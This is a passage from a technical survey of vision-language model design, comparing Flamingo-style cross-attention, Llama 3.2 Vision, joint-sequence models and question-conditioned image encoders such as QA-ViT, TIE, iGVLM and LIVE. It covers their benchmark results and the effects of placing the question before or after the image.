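If the model always gives its most probable answer, it can be right about at most one of the two collars, however the question is worded. An instruction-aware Q-Former could still distinguish the photographs if their patch features differed and only the compression had removed the colour.

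Exact ties like this must be rare, and how much detail a small set of tokens loses in practice depends on the task. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter language model with up to 1,156 visual tokens per image, then with a Q-Former that condensed them to 128 or 32 without access to the question. On charts and documents, the average score fell from 74.2 to 62.7 with 128 tokens and 56.0 with 32. On general questions, it fell only from 60.6 to 57.8 and 56.9. Some of the loss may come from the difficulty of training a compressor, but missing detail would produce this larger drop on charts and documents.

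Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024), in *What matters when building vision-language models?*, found no such drawback when they developed Idefics2. With a Perceiver Resampler, their model averaged 71.7 across four benchmarks using 64 tokens and 71.2 using 128, but only one of the four tests reading text in images. When they later split each image into four crops and encoded these alongside the whole image, for 320 tokens in total, the gains were largest on benchmarks that require reading text.

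The resampler learns from the language model's errors, so the captions and other text in the training data influence which details it generally keeps. But when the model is given a particular question, the resampler cannot favour the detail needed to answer it.

### Compared with the instruction-aware Q-Former

| | Instruction-aware Q-Former | Flamingo's gated cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| When the reading happens | Once, before generation | At every added layer and text position, including the words of the answer |
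| How much of the question is available | All of it, processed by the Q-Former itself | The words up to that position, processed by the language model |
| What can be reused for a new question | Patch features | Visual tokens, with their keys and values |
| The language model's own weights | Frozen, with no layers added | Frozen, with new layers between them |

Because of the causal mask, the attention query at each text position can depend only on that word and the ones before it. At "colour" in "What colour is the collar?", the query cannot depend on "collar". Positions from the end of the question onwards, which produce the answer, have access to the whole question. The Q-Former has access to the whole instruction from its first block, but it processes the words in only 12 blocks. In the largest Flamingo, the text has passed through more than 70 layers of a 70-billion-parameter language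 model by the last cross-attention layer.

Flamingo can also draw new information from the image during a long answer. Suppose the model has named the fence and goes on to describe what stands behind it. The new words produce new attention queries, which can pick out the bushes. A Q-Former's 32 tokens are already fixed by then, and if the instruction mentioned only the fence, they may contain little about the bushes.

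Because text cannot affect Flamingo's 64 visual tokens, a server can compute them once per image, along with their keys and values at each added layer, and reuse them for every question about that image and every generated word.

Both designs freeze the language model, but Flamingo adds far more parameters. Its 80B model contains a 70-billion-parameter language model, and the new layers account for most of the difference. InstructBLIP trains only its Q-Former, which is much smaller. When Alayrac and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo's pretrained language model instead of freezing it, the overall score dropped from 70.7 to 62.7. They attribute the drop to the model forgetting what it had learned from text.

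### Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta adopted the design for its Llama models, with a much larger set of visual tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding cross-attention layers after every fourth self-attention layer of a frozen language model. Meta released models of this type later that year as Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 and 90 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes them as the text-only Llama 3.1 with a separately trained cross-attention adapter.

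*MOSS-Video-Preview* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built on the 11B version. It has 40 layers, with gated cross-attention at positions 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38 and self-attention at the other 32. If the count starts at zero, as is usual in code, the first cross-attention layer follows three self-attention layers, and each later one follows four. The eight cross-attention layers have about 1.7 billion parameters, roughly twice as many as the vision encoder. In Meta's experiments with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cross-attention layers had about 100 billion parameters.

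In Llama's image pathway, text positions attend directly to the encoder's output, without a resampler. Each image has 2,308 tokens, which matches four tiles of 24 by 24 patches plus one summary vector per tile. Meta's team found that encoders trained to match images with captions lose fine detail about where things are, so they appended features from five intermediate encoder layers to those of the last one, giving each patch 7,680 numbers. They also trained the encoder instead of freezing it. These changes make the encoder less likely to miss a detail, but it still produces the same tokens for every question. Only the video pathway uses a Perceiver Resampler, which merges up to 32 frames into one.

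The design was meant partly to protect the model's text abilities. Llama 3.2 responds to text-only input exactly as Llama 3.1 does, according to *Llama Herd Expands*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. The design was also meant to reduce computation, since visual tokens that stay outside the text sequence don't pass through the language model's large feed-forward layers.

*CoME-VL* (2026) gives a formula for the saving in attention. With $N_t$ text tokens and $N_v$ visual tokens, self-attention over a joint sequence compares about $(N_t + N_v)^2$ pairs of positions, while cross-attention compares $N_t N_v$. Meta's training data averaged 192 text tokens for the 2,308 visual tokens. At those lengths, a joint self-attention layer would compare $2{,}500^2$, or 6.25 million, pairs (half that with a causal mask). A text-only self-attention layer plus a cross-attention layer would compare $192^2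 + 192 \times 2{,}308$, or 480,000.

### Cross-attention or one joint sequence?

Most current models nevertheless place the visual tokens in the language model's input, as LLaVA does. Laurençon and colleagues compared this arrangement with cross-attention, using the same pretrained components and the same amount of training data. With the language model and vision encoder frozen, cross-attention scored 66.7 and LLaVA's arrangement scored 60.3. When they adapted both components with LoRA, which trains small additions to existing weight matrices, LLaVA's arrangement scored higher, at 69.5 compared with 67.3.

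The cross-attention model lost that second comparison even though it was larger, with 10 billion parameters to the other model's 8.3 billion, according to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024). The same paper notes that the models weren't tested on text-only tasks, where adapting the language model might have hurt performance. *Efficient Architectures for High Resolution Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that cross-attention performed better when the language model stayed frozen. This is probably because, without cross-attention, a frozen model has to process unfamiliar visual tokens with attention layers trained only on text, while cross-attention adds new layers trained to handle them.

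Böhle and colleagues ran a closer comparison using a current training recipe. They started from Helium1-2B, a text-only language model, and trained all its weights. Cross-attention scored about 1.5% lower on average over nine benchmarks, with the largest deficits on charts and infographics. In a second experiment, they added cross-attention to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had been trained on joint sequences, and kept the language model frozen. The average drop was 6.8%.

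| Test | Language model | Cross-attention | Joint sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurençon and colleagues, average of four | Frozen | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| Laurençon and colleagues, average of four | Adapted with LoRA | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| Böhle and colleagues, charts (ChartQA) | Helium1, trained | 75.9 | 80.0 |
| Böhle and colleagues, infographics (InfographicVQA) | Helium1, trained | 51.8 | 55.3 |
| Böhle and colleagues, documents (DocVQA) | Helium1, trained | 85.8 | 87.2 |
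| Böhle and colleagues, diagrams (AI2D) | Helium1, trained | 66.2 | 64.6 |
| Böhle and colleagues, infographics (InfographicVQA) | Qwen2.5-VL, frozen | 57.4 | 75.1 |

The comparison in the last row is uneven because the joint-sequence score comes from the original, fully trained Qwen model, while the cross-attention version had only 25,000 steps to learn a new way of processing images. The Helium1 results are better evidence about the architectures, and they show a small gap on most tasks.

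The gap may arise because a joint sequence lets the language model's layers process the visual tokens further, while cross-attention leaves them as the connector produced them. Böhle and colleagues tested part of this by also passing the visual tokens through the language model's feed-forward layers. Scores on charts and documents rose from 55.7 to 58.1 in a small-scale run, scores on general questions fell from 44.1 to 43.2, and training took about 75% more memory. This extra processing doesn't depend on the question. The processing in a joint sequence doesn't either when the image comes first, because the causal mask prevents visual tokens from attending to later text. The comparisons therefore cover two ways of reading the same query-independent features, and neither result shows what conditioning those features on the question would add.

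Some models combine the two arrangements. *NVLM* (2024) presents three 72-billion-parameter versions of one model. One uses a joint sequence, one uses cross-attention, and a hybrid uses both. The hybrid places a thumbnail of the whole image in the text sequence and processes the detailed tiles through cross-attention.

### Long video and live streams

Interest in cross-attention has revived because a video can produce more visual tokens than a text sequence can hold. In a simulated live stream, Böhle and colleagues found that cross-attention ran at 6.8 frames per second, compared with 1.2 for a joint sequence, and used about a fifth of the memory. Their captioning model receives two frames per second and replaces the keys and values each time, so memory use hardly grows during the video. When GPT-4o judged the outputs on short sports clips, the three-billion-parameter model won up to 39.4%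 of comparisons, close to the 41.5% won by LiveCC-7B-Instruct, a larger model built for live commentary.

Wang and colleagues go further by letting new frames arrive while the model is replying, so that it can correct itself. Each frame takes up one placeholder in the text, and its keys and values go into a separate store that the model can read when it generates the next word. With 256 frames, their 11B model produced its first word in about a fifth of the time Qwen2.5-VL-7B took and generated text 2.7 times as fast, though they call this comparison non-standardised. Its overall quality is lower than Qwen's, which they attribute mainly to data and scale. They did not measure how well it understands a live scene.

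Very long inputs still take a lot of memory and compute. *LV-XAttn* (2025) handles videos whose visual tokens don't fit on one GPU by splitting the cross-attention across several, with little communication between them. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) drops many of the image features in the 11B Llama model, since most of the attention goes to the same features from one cross-attention layer to the next. *CrossLMM* (2025) keeps a pooled summary of the video in the text sequence and adds cross-attention every few layers, so that both the text and the summary tokens can look up details in the original visual tokens that the pooling removed.

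In the captioning model of Böhle and colleagues, text positions can attend only to the latest frame, so the model discards older frames to save memory. It retains only the information that a marker token placed after each frame has extracted from it. Giving the text access to all frames raised accuracy on Video-MME, a general video benchmark, from 56.9% to 59.0%, so the markers keep most of what the questions need. If someone asks about a dog's collar before the video starts, the markers come after the question, which can therefore influence what they extract from each frame. If the question comes after the video, it can't influence the markers, and any details of the collar they didn't capture are lost when the frames are discarded.

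## How can the question enter the vision encoder itself?

Vision encoders usually learn from images and captions, without questions. Many come from CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Adding a question gives the vision encoder's layers inputs they were not trained to process, which can damage the features the question is supposed to improve. Existing designs differ mainly in where they add the question and how they limit this damage.

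Pix2Struct, a 2023 model for screenshots and documents, draws the question as a header above the image. The encoder then processes the question as pixels, with no change to the network. Ganz and colleagues consider this a poor fit for general images because the method relies heavily on pretraining aimed at reading text.

### QA-ViT: question tokens in the upper layers

Ganz and colleagues built QA-ViT, which adds the question to a frozen encoder through the self-attention it already has. The language model's own encoder turns the question into one vector per token. If the language model has no encoder, as in LLaVA, its input embeddings take this role. For each conditioned layer, a small MLP maps the question vectors to the width of the patch features, giving $F_Q$. The layer appends $F_Q$ to the $M$ patch vectors $F_V$, applies its frozen self-attention to the whole sequence, and keeps the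 outputs at the patch positions:

$$F' = \mathrm{Attn}\big([F_V;\, F_Q]\big)_{1..M}, \qquad F_{VQ} = P(F') + \tanh(\beta)\,P_g(F').$$

$P$ is the layer's frozen output projection, $P_g$ is a new trained one beside it, and the gate $\beta$ starts at zero.

A little algebra shows what the appended tokens can do. For one attention head, let $o_i$ be the output that patch $i$ would have without the question, $\lambda_i$ the share of its attention that goes to the question tokens, and $u_i$ the weighted average of the question's values. Adding positions to a softmax leaves the ratios between the existing weights unchanged, so the new output is exactly

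$$o_i' = (1-\lambda_i)\,o_i + \lambda_i\,u_i.$$

In the first conditioned layer, therefore, the question cannot change how any head weights the patches. It mixes some text information into each patch vector and can reduce the output of some heads more than others. In the next layer, the altered patch vectors produce different attention queries, keys and values, so from then on the question can change which patches a head draws on. For the collar question, the patch at the dog's neck might take in information from the word "collar" in one layer and gather detail from its neighbours in the next. Such a design needs several conditioned layers to have much effect on what the encoder gathers from the image.

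The same equation shows that QA-ViT's gate protects the original features less than Flamingo's does. Flamingo's new layers add exactly nothing at the start of training. In QA-ViT, $\tanh(0)=0$ switches off only $P_g$, and the question tokens still receive part of the attention. With 576 patches, one summary vector, 20 question tokens and equal attention scores, their share $\lambda$ is 20/597, or 3.4%. If the question tokens scored 3 points higher than the patches, it would be 41%. The original features are preserved at the start of training only if the frozen attention happens to give the unfamiliar tokens little weight.

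QA-ViT's other safeguard is that it leaves the lower layers alone. The standard setting apparently conditions the top 12 of CLIP's 24 layers, since it adds as many parameters as conditioning every second layer. Let $h(I)$ be the features halfway up. For a fixed question, the output is a function of $h(I)$, so the data-processing inequality gives

$$\mathrm{MI}\big(I;\,E(I,q)\big) \le \mathrm{MI}\big(I;\,h(I)\big).$$

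QA-ViT can therefore preserve a detail that the upper half would have dropped, but it can't recover one that the lower half has already lost. A server could also compute $h(I)$ once per image and rerun only the upper half for each new question.

Training uses about three million examples and the ordinary language-modelling loss on the answer. It updates the connector, the new parts, and small LoRA adapters in the language model. Captioning examples have no question, so the encoder receives a randomly chosen request for a short description.

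### QID: one question vector when data are scarce

New layers need training data, which can be scarce in specialised fields. In *QID*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-VL-Chat, a model of about seven billion parameters, on 1,000 examples per dataset. Adding QA-ViT to LoRA lowered the score on the three datasets with infographics, forms and tables, and raised it on the two with photographs. The researchers suspect that scores fell because the new projection inside the attention block changes the layer's behaviour and there is too little data to train it.

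QID therefore leaves the block's structure and weights unchanged. It represents the whole question as one vector, the output of CLIP's text encoder at the end-of-sentence token. An MLP maps this vector to the dimension of the patch embeddings, and QID appends the result to the patch sequence as an extra token, which it discards after the block. QID also adds to each patch a trained correction that depends only on the patch's position. The correction is meant to offset the disturbance from the extra token and to strengthen information about layout. Since the corrections are the same for every image and question, the model can store them as a fixed table after training.

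Two additions during training are meant to stretch the small dataset. The first perturbs the question vector $q$ with random noise $\epsilon$ of a set relative size $\sigma$:

$$\tilde q = q + \sigma\,\lVert q\rVert\,\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\epsilon\rVert}, \qquad q' = \frac{\tilde q}{\lVert \tilde q\rVert}.$$

In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $q$, so the cosine similarity between $q$ and $q'$ is close to $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. For $\sigma = 0.1$ that is 0.995. The model thus receives many slightly different versions of each question and must give the same answer to all of them.

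The second addition is a penalty on the entropy of the attention from the question position to the patches. Equal attention to 576 patches has an entropy of $\ln 576 = 6.36$, while equal attention to four patches has an entropy of only 1.39, so the penalty favours concentration on a small area, where the answer to a question about a document usually is. The penalty affects the visual features only indirectly, because the model discards the question position's output. The visual features change through attention in the other direction, from the patches to the question, which the penalty influences only because both directions depend on the same mapped vector.

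### TIE: every layer, with a trained encoder

Thirukovalluru and colleagues abandon the frozen encoder. Their Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder, or TIE, encodes the question with T5-Large, a separate text encoder of 0.3 billion parameters, and supplies the resulting vectors to every layer of an image encoder of the same size. With $X$ for the patch vectors and $Q$ for the question vectors, one layer computes (normalisation omitted)

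$$\tilde X = X + \mathrm{Attn}\big(X,\,[X;\,Q]\big), \qquad X' = \tilde X + \mathrm{FFN}(\tilde X), \qquad Q' = Q + \mathrm{FFN}(Q),$$

where the first argument of $\mathrm{Attn}$ supplies the attention queries and the second the keys and values. The question vectors skip attention altogether, because T5 has already related the words to one another and preliminary experiments gave better results this way. They still pass through each layer's feed-forward network, which adapts them to the patch vectors at that depth. Nothing in $Q'$ depends on the image. For a page cut into tiles, the model could therefore compute the question's path once and use it for every tile.

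Training starts from PerceptionLM, a vision-language model whose encoder and language model already work together. It updates the image encoder and the connector on 37 million image-question pairs and keeps T5 and the language model frozen. No gate limits the question's influence at the start of training, so the encoder's features can change substantially. But the frozen language model must still be able to use them, which probably limits how far they drift.

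The paper compares three ways of bringing in the text, using a model with a one-billion-parameter language model. The standard version averages 62.02 across the paper's benchmarks. A version that gives every layer the same T5 vectors, without the feed-forward steps, scores 61.87, and one that adds separate cross-attention layers scores 62.36 but uses about 30% more parameters. The unconditioned baseline scores 60.49, so adding the text by any of these mechanisms matters much more than which one is used.

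The steerable encoder of Ruthardt and colleagues, which adds cross-attention to a frozen ViT, shows that word-by-word conditioning does not require retraining the encoder.

### iGVLM: one vector sets scale and shift

The conditioned branch of *iGVLM* goes back to the idea behind FiLM. A CLIP text encoder summarises the instruction in one vector, and a linear layer maps it to a vector $c$ in the image encoder's space. In every transformer block, $c$ determines how to rescale and shift the normalised patch vectors before both self-attention and the feed-forward network. In the usual form of this technique, adaptive layer normalisation, the operation is

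$$\mathrm{AdaLN}(x, c) = \big(1+\gamma(c)\big)\odot \mathrm{LN}(x) + \beta(c),$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ is ordinary layer normalisation, $\odot$ multiplies number by number, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained functions.

Unlike appended tokens, this method can change which patches a head attends to in the first layer, because it alters the patch vectors before the layer computes its attention queries and keys. Suppose again that the first number in each patch vector represents the fence and the second the collar, and that the collar question triples the second. The fence patch $(1,0)$ stays the same, and the collar patch $(0,1)$ becomes $(0,3)$. If two dogs have identical collars, the same scaling strengthens both. To favour the dog on the left, the model has to use the position information in the patch vectors, and the one summary vector has to express "left" as well as "collar".

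A second, unmodified copy of the encoder runs alongside. With $y_c$ for the conditioned features and $y_0$ for the original ones, the output is

$$y = Z\big(\mathrm{Norm}(y_c)\big) + y_0,$$

where $Z$ is a linear projection whose weights start at zero. Training thus begins from exactly the original features, as it does in Flamingo and does not in QA-ViT. When the paper removed the unmodified branch from its 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 80.2% to 60.2%, a much larger loss than from removing any other part. Some of that may reflect the difficulty of training the remaining branch without a good starting point. How untouched the second copy really is remains uncertain, because the paper calls it frozen and also describes a second training stage that optimises all components together.

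iGVLM's authors tried cross-attention too, in place of the scaling. On MMStar, a benchmark whose questions are chosen to require the image, it scored 33.0 instead of 34.7, but on VQAv2 it scored 79.4 instead of 79.1. Together with TIE's slightly better result for cross-attention, this gives no strong reason to prefer either mechanism.

### LIVE and FocalLens: training against the answer

In the designs so far, the encoder learns from a language model's errors. Mao and colleagues remove the language model and train the encoder to produce a vector that matches the answer. Their system, LIVE (Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings), starts from SigLIP, a pair of encoders similar to CLIP. SigLIP's frozen text encoder $T$ turns the question $q$ into one vector. A linear layer expands that vector into several tokens, which join the image patches as input to the image encoder $E$. The image encoder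 then outputs a single vector for the image $I$ and question together, $z = E(I, T(q))$.

The training data consist of an image, a question and an answer $a$. For every pairing of image-question $i$ with answer $j$ in a batch, the loss is

$$\ell_{ij} = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-y_{ij}\,(t\, z_i \cdot T(a_j) + b)\big)\Big),$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer belongs to that image and question and −1 if it doesn't, and $t$ and $b$ are trained numbers. Suppose $t = 10$, $b = -5$ and the similarity is 0.8, so that the expression in the inner brackets equals 3. For a correct answer the loss is then 0.05, and for a wrong one 3.05. Training pulls $z$ towards the right answer's vector and away from the others.

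To answer a question, the system computes text vectors for a list of possible answers and picks the one nearest to the encoder's output. This takes little compute, since the largest version has 891 million parameters in total, but the system can only choose from the answers it is given.

Such training needs many specific questions about each image, and existing datasets had too few. Mao and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multimodal language model from Google, to generate interesting visual questions and answers for each of ImageNet's training photographs. The questions for a photograph of a snowmobile covered the main activity, the colour of the child's jacket and what the adult was wearing on their head. The resulting dataset has about 16.4 million triplets of image, question and answer. Gemini then sorted the questions into 66 categories of very uneven size. About 2.2 million questions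 concern what something is made of, and only 140 concern fractal patterns.

The mixture matters because the loss trains the model to distinguish the right answer from the other answers in a batch. Earlier encoders conditioned on captions and then learned to match those same captions, which a model can do by copying the text. LIVE avoids this direct copying because a question differs from its answer. But the model can still infer from a question what kind of answer to expect, and so rule out most of a batch without the image. It needs the image only to rule out wrong answers that belong to similar questions. If LIVE draws its batches of 8,192 at random, each contains about 1,100 questions about materials, so the model has to use the image to tell wood from metal. For rare kinds of question, it may be able to choose the right answer from the question's wording alone.

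*FocalLens* (Hsieh, Vasu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method with much less data, the roughly 150,000 examples in LLaVA's instruction-tuning set. Of these, 60,000 are conversations with several questions about one image. For example, one photograph of a dog is paired with "What is the dog wearing?" and with a question about its breed. FocalLens puts such questions in the same batch, so that the answer to one serves as a wrong answer for the other. An encoder that ignores the question produces the same vector for both and cannot match both answers. LIVE has about 13 questions per image but forms its batches at random, so fewer than one example in a hundred would share a batch with another question about the same image. Wrong answers taken from other questions about the same image teach the encoder to use the question, while those taken from similar questions about other images teach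 it to use the image.

The main version, FocalLens-CLIP, adds the instruction to CLIP's image encoder as one extra token, so that the similarity between two images can depend on the instruction. For example, a search by colour should rank a red square closer to a red circle than a blue circle is, and a search by shape should do the reverse. A fixed encoder gives each image a single vector, so its ranking is the same in both searches. On generated images of this kind, CLIP's retrieval score was 90 for shape and 57 for colour, while FocalLens-CLIP scored 94 and 87. Text leakage cannot explain the improvement, because every image in a search receives the same instruction. Extra training might explain part of it, since CLIP received none.

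Another version, FocalLens-MLLM, adds a special token to the end of LLaVA's input and trains the language model's output at that token to match the answer. It doesn't generate text, but it still runs the whole language model, and the patch features entering that model don't depend on the query. On the generated images it was nearly perfect for colour. But at finding other photographs of the same person, it scored 14.5, compared with 46.8 for FocalLens-CLIP. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that a language model's output is biased towards what words can describe, and a particular face is hard to put into words.

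### Diffusion models as ready-made conditioned encoders

Text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion already contain a network that processes images under the influence of text. The network learns to remove noise from a picture given a prompt, which enters through cross-attention at many depths. To use such a model as an encoder, one adds a known amount of noise to the photograph, supplies text as the prompt, runs the network for a single step and keeps its intermediate features. The text is a separate input, and all the original weights can stay frozen. However, the network was trained on captions, so a question is an unusual prompt, and the features can carry the prompt's wording along with the image content.

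### One summary vector or many tokens?

| Design | Where the question enters | Form of the question | Image encoder's weights | What protects the pretrained features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-ViT | Self-attention in the upper layers | One vector per token | Frozen | Untouched lower layers; gate on the new projection |
| QID | Self-attention in selected layers | One vector | Frozen | Unchanged attention blocks; positional correction |
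| TIE | Self-attention in every layer | One vector per token | Trained | Pretrained start; frozen language model |
| iGVLM | Normalisation in every layer | One vector | Frozen, at least in the first stage | Second copy of the encoder; projection that starts at zero |
| LIVE | Input sequence | One vector, expanded into several tokens | Trained | Pretrained start |
| FocalLens-CLIP | Input sequence | One vector | Trained | Pretrained start |

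With one vector per token, a patch can match "collar" separately from "colour". A summary must fit the whole question into one vector, including which word goes with which. "Is the dog to the left of the man?" and "Is the man to the left of the dog?" contain the same words, so their summaries differ only to the extent that the text encoder represents word order. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that LIVE works best with simple, direct questions, and that its text encoder may handle negation and complex relations poorly. iGVLM cuts off text after 77 tokens, so the end of a long question never reaches its image encoder.

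The loss matters less in iGVLM and QID because their language models still receive the full question and can work out the relations themselves, whereas LIVE and FocalLens-CLIP cannot recover what the summary omits.

There is little direct evidence on whether to use all the question's tokens or a single vector. Le and colleagues tried QA-ViT both ways, with the end-of-sentence vector as the single vector. With 1,000 training examples, QA-ViT averaged 36.9 over the five datasets with all the tokens and 36.4 with the single vector. The single vector scored slightly higher on infographics and forms and lower on the other three. QID also uses one vector but averaged 38.3, so its advantage must come from its other changes.

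How the text vectors are made seems to matter a little more. QA-ViT scored 72.0% on VQAv2 with vectors from T5's encoder, which reflect each word's context, and 71.0% with input embeddings, which do not. In TIE, replacing T5 with the language model's input embeddings lowered the average score from 62.02 to 61.42. Input embeddings still gave at least half of the improvement over the baseline in both systems.

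Training the encoder to depend on instructions can also make it much less accurate when the instruction is missing or badly chosen. Without an instruction, LIVE classified only 49.3% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 68.2% with "Classify the main object", the best of several prompts that Gemini proposed. Accuracy may also be lower on types of question left out of training. When Mao and colleagues left out all questions about basic properties during training, accuracy on those questions was 74.1%, compared with between 82% and 84% for each of the other three groups they held out.

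Every new question also requires another pass through the conditioned layers. For a single pass, the measured increase in time and memory is modest. TIE took 0.16 seconds per example and used 4.12 GB of memory, compared with 0.15 seconds and 3.48 GB for the unconditioned model. With a seven-billion-parameter language model, iGVLM, which runs two encoders, processed 11.1 examples per second instead of 13.5. The difference is larger for someone who asks ten questions about one photograph, because an unconditioned encoder would run only once.

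### At which layer should the question enter?

Ganz and colleagues tested four placements in QA-ViT, on general questions (VQAv2) and on questions about writing in photographs (TextVQA).

| Layers that receive the question | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 44.7 |
| Lower half | 67.9 | 41.7 |
| Every second layer | 70.7 | 46.6 |
| All | 69.5 | 45.9 |
| Upper half | 72.0 | 48.7 |

Adding the question to the lower half of the encoder's layers gave worse results than leaving it out. Ganz and colleagues argue that this is because lower layers record local detail, which should not be disturbed, while upper layers form more abstract features, where details that matter to the question are more likely to get lost.

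LIVE does not show the same pattern. Mao and colleagues inserted the question at layer 1, 4 or 8 of a smaller encoder. They tested the model on GQA, which contains questions about objects and their relations, and MMVP, which uses pairs of similar images that differ in some detail.

| Layer where the question enters | GQA | MMVP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.4 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| 8 | 68.2 | 68.7 |

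LIVE concludes that relations benefit from inserting the question late and fine detail from inserting it early. The scores differ by only 0.8 points on each benchmark, which is weak support. On MMVP, LIVE's scores in each of nine categories move in steps of one thirtieth, which implies about 30 test items per category and 270 in total, so 0.8 points is about two items. The paper reports no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

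The depth at which the question enters seems to have hardly mattered in LIVE, although it changed QA-ViT's scores by 4 to 7 points. A likely reason is that LIVE trains the whole encoder. QA-ViT's encoder layers are frozen and cannot adjust to the question, so adding it in the lower half disturbs more of them than adding it in the upper half. TIE fits this explanation, since it trains the encoder, adds the question at every layer and still improves on its baseline. Similarly, the convolutional network of de Vries and colleagues, with its original weights frozen, gained most from conditioning its later stages. But these systems also differ in their data and objectives, and neither Ganz and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues varied the depth in both a frozen and a trained copy of the same encoder.

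## What do models with query-independent encoders do instead?

A model whose vision encoder never receives the question can still use the question to select information from the image. Its language model attends more to the visual tokens that are relevant to the question. If the question comes before the image in the prompt, or the attention mask lets visual tokens attend to the question, the language model also changes how it represents those tokens. Developers can also give the model more visual tokens, drop irrelevant ones, or re-encode part of the image once the question is known.

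### What the causal mask allows

The table shows a sequence of four visual tokens from an image, v1 to v4, followed by three text tokens for the question "Collar colour?". A dot means that the row's token can attend to the column's token.

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | collar | colour | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | ● | | | | | | |
| v2 | ● | ● | | | | | |
| v3 | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| v4 | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | |
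| collar | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| colour | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| ? | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

The 12 empty cells at the upper right prevent the visual positions from attending to the question, while the 12 full cells at the lower left let the text positions attend to the image. In one layer, "colour" can put most of its attention weight on the token that covers the dog's neck, and in the next layer "?" can get that information by attending to "colour".

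An experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B suggests that the position that produces the answer does not need to attend to the image directly, because the question's positions have already taken in the image information. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, blocked attention from the answer position to chosen parts of the prompt, in every layer. When the question came after the image, blocking attention to the image left accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items unchanged at 58.8%, while blocking attention to the question lowered it by 5.6 points.

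### Putting the question first

If the question comes before the image, every visual token can attend to the whole question. The visual tokens then become query-conditioned inside the language model, even though the encoder's output is unchanged. But the question tokens can no longer attend to the image.

Abhinandan and colleagues compared the vectors at the image positions with those the model computes for the image alone. With the question after the image, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, and the difference came from the system prompt, which precedes the image in both orders. With the question first, the average was 0.86, and the most affected patches fell to 0.62. When they decoded these vectors into words, more of the words related to the question.

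Accuracy still fell in four of the five models they tested. Their main benchmark, NaturalBench, scores questions in groups, and a group counts as correct only if every answer in it is right.

| Model | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 | 27.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6 | 35.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2 | 22.6 |

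LLaVA-1.5 scored zero because it answered "Yes" to everything. Other groups also found that models do worse when the question comes before the image. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that this order lowered the average over 12 benchmarks by 2.1 to 6.3 points in models from the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports higher accuracy with the image first, with the largest gaps on harder reasoning benchmarks.

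One explanation is that the question is too far from the answer when it comes first, with hundreds of visual tokens between them. In the blocking experiment, cutting the answer position's attention to the question made no difference in that order, while cutting its attention to the image lowered the score by 9.6 points. The gap between the two orders also grew from 5 points with 64 visual tokens to 8 with 324. Abhinandan and colleagues report that the model settled early on a wrong answer in 41% of cases with the question first, against 2% with the question last. That comparison is less informative, because they selected those cases for being wrong in one order and right in the other.

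The other explanation is that these models were trained on prompts with the image first, so the reversed order is unfamiliar. When the experimenters supplied both the image and the question twice, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.4 with the image first in each pair and 35.4 with the question first, although the content was identical. The drop therefore shows that a model trained in one order does badly in the other, not that query-conditioned visual tokens are worse. A fair test would have to train a model with the question first.

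### Supplying the question or the image twice

Placing the question both before and after the image lets it condition the visual tokens while also keeping it close to the answer, and adds about 1% to the prompt's length. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this gave 35.0 on NaturalBench, the same as the ordinary order within rounding error. The score rose from 31.8 to 37.5 on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match similar captions to the right pictures, but fell from 83.4 to 82.1 on the open-ended questions of VQAv2. Conditioning the visual tokens this way therefore has no consistent benefit, even with the question close to the answer.

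Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of repeating part of the prompt. The table gives the change in average score across 12 benchmarks, relative to a prompt with one image followed by one question.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma 3 | MiniCPM 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, image, question | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Image, question, question | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Image, question, image | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
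| Image, question, image, question | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.8 |

The comparison between "image, image, question" and "image, question, image" matters most, because the second copy of the image can attend to the question only when it comes after it. The average difference is 0.1 points, and in MiniCPM it has the opposite sign. In three example images, the second copy did attend more to the relevant regions when it followed the question, but the added attention hardly affected the scores.

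Some of the benefit of a second image does not depend on what it shows. In a separate test, the researchers placed an image of random noise after the question and allowed the answer to draw only on that image's positions and a short cue. The Qwen2.5-VL models scored 21.1 to 33.4 points higher than with the cue alone. The noise contained no evidence, so its positions must have stored information copied from the real image and the question. This copying is closely related to text leakage, and it means a gain from query-conditioned visual tokens can come from extra working space.

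### Attention in both directions

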